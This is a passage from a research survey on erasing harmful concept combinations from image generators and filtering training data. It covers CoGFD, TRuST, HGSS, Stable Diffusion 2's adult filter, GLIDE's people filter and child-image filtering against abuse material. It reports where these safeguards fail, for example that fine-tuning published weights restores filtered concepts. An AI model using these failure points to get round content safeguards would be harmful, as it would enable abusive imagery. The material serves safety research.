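Nie and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for each of ten themes involving such combinations. They gave each method one prompt per theme, such as "child drinking wine", and tested the edited model on the other 99, such as "underage teen with a cocktail". They generated five pictures per prompt, or 495 per theme, and people judged whether each picture showed the theme. For all ten themes, the model edited with CoGFD produced the fewest pictures that did, so the edit affects more than the phrase the developer enters.

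However, the comparison gives CoGFD an advantage. GPT-4 expanded the single prompt into a list for CoGFD, while the other methods got only the prompt. UCE's results with nine terms for nudity suggest that longer lists help other methods too. ChatGPT also wrote the test prompts, so they may resemble the list that CoGFD trained on. The chart of results has no bar for the unedited model, so readers can't tell how much of each theme CoGFD removed.

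None of the ten themes is nudity, gore or a violent act. Five concern minors who drink, smoke, drive, work or use weapons. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, and Muslims drinking alcohol or eating pork. Nie and colleagues did not test hostile prompts, so their results don't show whether an optimized prompt could restore an erased combination. Their published sample prompts also name the parts fairly directly, in phrases such as "minor sipping alcohol at a party".

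If CoGFD were applied to violence, GPT-4 would probably split "two men fighting" into "man" and "fight", and the loss would then protect "fight", which the developer wants to erase. Underage drinking doesn't raise this problem. To avoid it, the developer would have to describe the scene through parts that are all worth keeping, such as men, raised fists and a bruised face. No published test shows whether that works.

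### Results on other models and with other methods

The best independent test of CoGFD comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, has 51 pairs of concepts that are harmless alone but not together, such as a syringe and white powder. Twelve of the pairs concern violence and physical harm, and five concern sexual content. They tested several erasure methods on SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts (the number is given as four in one sentence of the paper), and trained a classifier to evaluate the images.

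The table gives some of their results in percent. The middle column shows how often the model drew both concepts when prompted with a pair unrelated to the erased one. Of the erasure methods, KSCU prevented the most unsafe combinations. The system prompt is an instruction and does not change the weights.

| Method | Unsafe combination drawn | Unrelated pairs drawn | Single concepts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
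| Unedited SDXL | 77.3 | 88.5 | 95.9 |
| System prompt | 73.4 | 78.2 | 96.5 |
| CoGFD | 62.4 | 74.5 | 95.4 |
| UCE | 61.4 | 70.2 | 93.1 |
| ESD | 60.1 | 71.9 | 93.3 |
| KSCU | 55.4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |

CoGFD again preserved single concepts well, but it prevented no more of the unsafe combinations than UCE or ESD, and the model still drew most of them. The model also became worse at drawing unrelated pairs, much as Komaei Koma and colleagues saw after erasing nudity. The system prompt caused much of the same drop without changing any weights, so editing the weights may not fully explain the drop.

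Zhang and colleagues note that most of these methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used the default settings, so better tuning might help. They report only averages over the ten pairs, with no separate result for violence.

Erasing an unsafe combination is also easier on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on newer models, which are much better at combining concepts. In tests of unedited models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced the unsafe combination for 41 percent of the prompts and FLUX for 98 percent. The older model's rate was lower mainly because it drew both concepts in only 48 percent of its pictures, and 86 percent of those were unsafe.

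If a harmful combination had its own components in the network, a localized edit could target them. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of such components in FLUX's attention maps, which show where each word affects the picture. They found areas that matched the individual objects but none that matched the harmful relation between them. This is only weak evidence that no such components exist, because each map covers a single word, and no word in these prompts stands for the harm.

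*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) describes TRuST, a method that erases combinations by training only selected weights. These are the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the target prompt, and TRuST selects them again after every step because the set keeps changing. For combinations, the loss makes the predicted noise less sensitive to the selected weights, while a second term protects the model's performance on a collection of ordinary captioned pictures.

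On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Mansi and colleagues erased up to four combinations at once: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving, a child drinking alcohol and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol. The CLIP score for the targets fell from 31.3 to 21.1, and the score for other prompts stayed at 30.7. TRuST needed 60 training steps, compared with 150 for CoGFD.

Mansi and colleagues criticize CoGFD for preventing only the scenarios in its graph. TRuST doesn't use a graph, but the scores don't show whether erasing "child drinking alcohol" also prevents images of a teenager with a cocktail. Their hostile prompts all target nudity as a single concept, so they don't test the erased combinations.

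They also tried switching the selected weights off instead of training them. Switching off 23 weights removed Van Gogh's style but damaged unrelated pictures. The model could still draw dogs after they switched off the 14 weights selected for "dog". They conclude that information about a dog is spread across the network. If so, targeting a few fixed weights would be a poor way to erase a combination that includes a dog.

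### The number of combinations

Even a method that erased every combination on its list would still need the list to include enough combinations. With $n$ concepts, there are $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ possible triples.

| Concepts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Almost all of these are harmless, and a developer doesn't have to erase the rest one at a time, because editing one phrase also affects similar phrases. But someone still has to find the harmful ones, and each can be worded in many ways. In CoGFD's graph for underage drinking, GPT-4 gives seven terms for "kid" (counting "kid" itself), six for "drink" and seven for "wine", which can be combined in $7\times6\times7=294$ ways. The first round of listing produced six combinations, including the one the developer had entered.

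Zhang and colleagues add that the list can never be final, since a new meme or political event can make a harmless pair offensive. In their experiment, two image filters caught 21 and 25 percent of the unsafe pictures before training on TwoHamsters. After training, they caught 91 and 85 percent when the test used pairs they had seen, but only 68 and 70 percent when the pairs were new. Training on known pairs therefore helped the filters catch new ones, but editing a generator may not carry over to new pairs as well.

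A list of phrases also doesn't cover requests made with pictures. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that accept both text and images, includes a case with a photo of a person washing a puppy, a photo of a bleach bottle, and an instruction to replace the shampoo bottle in the first with the object in the second. Neither the photos nor the instruction is harmful alone. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-image-2, a commercial generator, to merge two harmless pictures, 77 percent of the results that contained both concepts were unsafe, compared with 96 percent for text prompts.

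### Changing the prompt's vectors instead of the weights

Some papers use "compositional erasure" or a similar phrase for other problems. Huang and colleagues mean putting several separately trained erasers into one model. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for removing one thing from a prompt that mentions several, such as the car from "a yellow car and a green tree". Its method, HGSS, runs during generation on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

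HGSS builds on an earlier method, Semantic Surgery, which subtracts the target from the prompt's vectors before the U-Net receives them:

$$\tilde c=c-\alpha\sum_k \omega_k\,\big[\mathcal E(t_k)-\mathcal E(\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $c$ stands for the prompt's vectors, $\mathcal E$ is the text encoder, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $t_k$ are the phrases in the prompt that refer to the target. The weights $\omega_k$ add up to one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

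Semantic Surgery chooses the phrases by their CLIP similarity to the target, so it can miss "poodle" when the target is "mammal". HGSS first looks for matching words and then checks WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. It uses CLIP similarity only if both fail. An extra rule stops it from treating the bat in "baseball bat" as a mammal. During the early denoising steps, HGSS adjusts the prompt's vectors to keep each remaining adjective attached to its noun, so that the tree stays green after the car is erased.

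This helps with two problems that Saha and colleagues found in edited models. After a general term such as "vehicle" was erased, members of the group still appeared in 81 to 84 percent of pictures with weight edits, 30 percent with Semantic Surgery and 10 percent with HGSS. Attributes ended up on the wrong object in 38 percent of cases with HGSS, close to the unedited model's rate and well below the rates after weight edits. But when the prompt named two objects, HGSS left more traces of the erased one than weight edits did (41 percent, compared with 24 to 33). On I2P, HGSS reduced detections of exposed body parts from 751 to 25.

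HGSS does not change the model's weights. Dai and colleagues present this as an advantage, because one copy of the model can serve users with different erasure targets, and generation takes only about 1.3 times as long as with Semantic Surgery. But as with other methods that work during generation, anyone with a copy of the model can skip HGSS and generate every combination the model could draw before.

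HGSS doesn't solve the problem that Nie and colleagues defined, either. It looks for phrases that refer to the target, but no single phrase refers to Superman in a prompt for a young man in blue tights and a red cape. WordNet doesn't list tights or capes as kinds of superhero, so HGSS would have to rely on CLIP similarity. If CLIP similarity picked out "red cape", HGSS would subtract the cape, which is one of the parts that combination erasure is supposed to keep.

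## Removing the content, or one of its parts, before training

Erasure methods edit a model that has already learned the unwanted content. A developer can instead remove pictures of that content, or of one of its parts, from the data before training. This takes far more computation than an edit, because the developer has to train the model again. If nudity and violence are hard to erase only because the model has already learned them, filtering the data should solve the problem.

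### Training without explicit pictures

Before training Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI removed adult content from the training data using an automatic detector from LAION, the organization that had compiled the data. Gandikota and colleagues compared this model with version 1.4 on the I2P prompts. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 produced 417, only 48 percent fewer. After erasure with ESD-u, version 1.4 produced about a third as many as version 2.0.

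Version 2.1 used a less strict filter. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, a test on the I2P prompts most likely to produce nudity gives NudeNet's detections for each body part:

| Body part | SD 1.4 | SD 2.1 | SD 1.4 after ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 116 | 29 | 15 |
| Male breasts | 25 | 18 | 2 |
| Genitalia | 18 | 2 | 1 |
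| Buttocks | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Bellies | 78 | 39 | 9 |
| Armpits | 99 | 45 | 18 |
| Feet | 31 | 46 | 13 |

Counts of genitalia and female breasts, which appear mostly in the kind of picture the filter removes, fell by 89 and 75 percent. Counts of bellies and armpits, which also appear in harmless pictures, fell by about half, and feet became more common. This roughly fits the expectation that a model can't generate body parts that were rare in its training data. Buttocks don't fit the pattern, and the counts for genitalia are small.

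In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The model's own safety checker flagged 20.9 percent of the pictures from version 1.5, 14.4 percent from version 2.1 and 11.3 percent from SD-XL, whose training data Stability AI has not described in detail. Version 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, produced fewer sexual images when the prompt contained explicit words. But some implicit prompts about art still produced images of naked women, including one that named only an artist known for surreal pencil drawings.

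Wu and colleagues also found prompts on which the newer versions were safer. Nearly all of these concerned sexual content, and few involved violence. This is weak evidence about violence because most of the test prompts were sexual, but a filter for adult content isn't designed to remove pictures of fights.

It is hard to tell why the nudity survived. The filter may have missed many explicit pictures, or the model may have combined bare skin and poses from pictures that the filter correctly kept. Stable Diffusion 2 also uses a different text encoder, so the versions differ in more than their training data. The model card for version 2.1, which Microsoft reproduces in its model catalog, says only that the filter would "partially mitigate" the presence of adult content.

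The filter also removed many harmless pictures, because it partly filtered out people, who are part of nudity but also appear in a great many other pictures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to generate people.

### Training without people

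OpenAI removed people on purpose from the data for a small public version of its generator GLIDE. In Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, the concern was that people could use a realistic generator to make disinformation and fake pictures of real individuals. The filter worked in several steps:

1. The researchers labeled several thousand training pictures by whether they showed people or humanlike objects.
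2. They took three crops of each picture and averaged the features that CLIP computed for them.
3. They trained a classifier on these features and set its threshold so that it missed fewer than 1 percent of the pictures with people.
4. They checked it on another 1,024 pictures and found no people among those it would have kept.

An earlier version of the filter missed people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and a more detailed CLIP model fixed the known cases.

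Nichol and colleagues then designed prompts to make the trained model draw people, but none produced a recognizable human. The model couldn't draw harmless people either. Without a concept of a person, it can't combine one with nudity or a weapon, so this one filter blocks many unwanted pictures, including combinations nobody has thought of. CoGFD, by contrast, needs a list of combinations to erase.

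The researchers also filtered out pictures of violent objects. They searched the data for terms such as "weapon" and "violence", trained a classifier on the results and refined it over several rounds. The model's behavior can't show how much this second filter contributed, because a model trained without pictures of people couldn't draw one person attacking another even if the violent objects had stayed in the data.

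Some of the damage had no obvious connection to people or weapons. The filtered model drew an orange triangle and a recycling symbol less accurately than a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. Nichol and colleagues think this is because the filtered dataset was smaller. The filtered model also still reproduced social stereotypes, drawing pinker toys for the prompt "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".

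A missing part can also come from outside the model. When Nichol and colleagues used an unfiltered CLIP model to guide the filtered generator, the two models together produced some recognizable facial expressions. The generator could also still fill in part of a user's picture, which may already contain a person.

### Why removing only the illegal pictures is not enough

Few developers would accept a generator that can't draw people, but a narrower filter could remove just one kind of person or activity. The most serious reason to want one is to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, gave this reason when he defended the filter in Stable Diffusion 2. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he said no critic could explain why it would make sense to release a model trained on both explicit content and images of children.

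Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, state the idea formally. Let $D$ be the training data, a set of pictures $x$ with captions $t$. For each concept $c$, a function $L_c(x)$ is true if the picture shows that concept and false otherwise. To filter a set of concepts $F$, the developer finds all the pictures that show any of them,

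$$D_F=\{(x,t)\in D:\ L_c(x)\text{ is true for some }c\in F\},$$

and trains the model on what is left, $D\setminus D_F$. The aim is to make an unwanted concept $u$ very difficult to generate. The filtered concepts don't have to include $u$ itself.

This last point matters for composable concepts. Suppose that $u$ always involves two constituents, $a$ and $b$, so that

$$D_u\subseteq D_a\cap D_b .$$

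If the developer removes only $D_u$, the model can still learn $a$ and $b$ from other pictures and may be able to combine them. Removing all of $D_a$ also removes $D_u$ and leaves the model with only $b$. United States law defines child sexual abuse material as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Deleting these illegal pictures is necessary, but it leaves lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography in the same dataset. Thorn, a child safety organization, and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

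Creţu and colleagues filtered out images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition of these images includes drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of a child's body, since a model could learn a shape from a sculpture and combine it with skin texture from a photograph.

A filter's effectiveness also depends on how well a detector can estimate $L_c$ and on which parts of the generator the developer retrains. Developers usually keep a ready-made text encoder, which may have learned the filtered concept from other data. Creţu and colleagues also kept one in their main experiments and trained only the denoising network from scratch.

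### A test with a harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children, including estimating age from faces, searching captions for words, and asking models questions about pictures. The best one used both captions and pictures, and caught 93.9 percent of the pictures with children in CC3M, a dataset of 2.3 million captioned pictures from the web. Only about 7 percent of the pictures in CC3M contained children, but the method removed 27 percent of the dataset, so about three in four of the removed pictures had no children in them. On LAION-Face, which has 34 million pictures with human faces, it caught 87.3 percent of the pictures with children and took nine days to run on eight powerful processors.

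They then trained generators with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset, keeping everything else the same. Testing for actual abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Glasses change how a face looks, and the model has to combine them with the concept of a child, which the filter has mostly removed. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

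Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce. Raters' confidence that a picture showed a child with glasses fell by 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for CC3M and by 2.1 for LAION-Face. The children also looked several years older than those generated by models trained on unfiltered data.

The difficulty nevertheless stayed low. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

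$$1-(1-r)^n .$$

To have a 95 percent chance of drawing the concept at least once, the filtered model needed 12 attempts when trained on CC3M and 9 when trained on LAION-Face, which correspond to success rates of about 23 and 30 percent per attempt. A model can therefore still draw a concept fairly often after a filter has removed 94 percent of the pictures of it.

Later fine-tuning undid most of the protection. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than the unfiltered one, and the CC3M model needed one more. Creţu and colleagues conclude that child filtering offers limited protection if a company keeps the model's weights private and none if it publishes them.

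A better detector might not change the conclusion about published weights. One experiment imitated a perfect filter by using a character that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not have seen in training, a Pokémon called Sprigatito that appeared in November 2022. Neither the character's name nor 20 descriptions of it made the model draw it, but after fine-tuning, the model could draw Sprigatito and could usually add glasses to it. The failed descriptions fit the argument that specific characters are harder to rebuild from parts than broad categories, although this is only one example. The fine-tuning result shows that further training can add even a concept the model has never seen.

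The study tested only one older architecture, with models and datasets that are small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger datasets, because more pictures of children would get past the filter and larger models generalize better. Their results suggest the same, since the model trained on more pictures needed fewer attempts. But dataset size may not explain that difference, because the filter also missed a larger share of children in LAION-Face, where every picture shows a face.

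The stand-in is also simpler than the actual content. Glasses affect a small part of the face, and adding concepts works best when each one affects a separate part of the picture. The experiment may therefore overstate how easily a filtered model could produce abuse images, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check this. They also tested filtering alone, but a company that keeps its model private would probably combine it with other safeguards.

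### What else the model loses

Pictures of children also contain parents, toys and parks. Creţu and colleagues therefore prompted their models for "playground", "mother" and "woman" and asked raters to judge the results. In their summary, they report that filtering made it harder to generate playgrounds and young women. The detailed results are more mixed:

- Playgrounds became harder to generate with LAION-Face but not with CC3M. Children are probably the people most likely to appear in a picture of a playground, so the filter may have removed most playgrounds from a dataset in which every picture shows a face. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, which may have left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.
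- Women were no harder to generate, but the filtered LAION-Face model drew them more often as paintings or in other artificial styles.
- Mothers looked older with both datasets, though they could be easier to generate than before. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a mother without a child in the picture is a simpler concept to learn.

A general measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, so it would have missed these effects, much as FID can miss damage from erasure. A filter with fewer false alarms did not solve the problem either. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked more artificial. With CC3M, however, playgrounds became harder to generate and mothers looked more artificial.

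Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to restore the model's ability to draw playgrounds, because more images of them would survive the filter. But they expect the shift in how mothers look to remain, because a filter that removes images of some kinds of mothers more often than others changes their proportions in a dataset of any size.

### How complete a filter has to be

The people filter for GLIDE and the child filter had very different results, and one reason may be how many pictures each missed. The number that slip through is

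$$N\,p\,(1-d),$$

where $N$ is the size of the dataset, $p$ is the share of pictures that show the concept, and $d$ is the share of those that the detector catches. For CC3M, this gives about 9,800 pictures of children, which was enough for the model to learn from. With the same $p$ and $d$, a dataset of two billion pictures would keep about 8.6 million. To get back down to 9,800, the detector would have to catch 99.993 percent.

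The number of missed pictures can't be the whole explanation, though. Even after a sample of 1,024 pictures with no people in it, about 0.3 percent of the pictures GLIDE's filter kept could still have shown people, which could be hundreds of thousands in a dataset of several hundred million. Perhaps far fewer got through, or those that did showed people too small or too dark for the model to learn from. Creţu and colleagues likewise suggest studying which pictures of children contribute most to what a model learns, so that detectors can focus on those.

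Filtering out people also left GLIDE with little from which to build a human figure, whereas a model trained without images of children still learns from adults, who share most of children's features. To keep a model from recombining what it has learned, a developer may therefore have to remove a broader concept than the one that causes the problem, and will lose more harmless pictures.

For violence, it is hard even to choose what to remove, because a picture of a beating can consist entirely of ordinary parts, such as people. Deleting people from the data would keep the model from generating that picture, but also from generating any other picture of a person.
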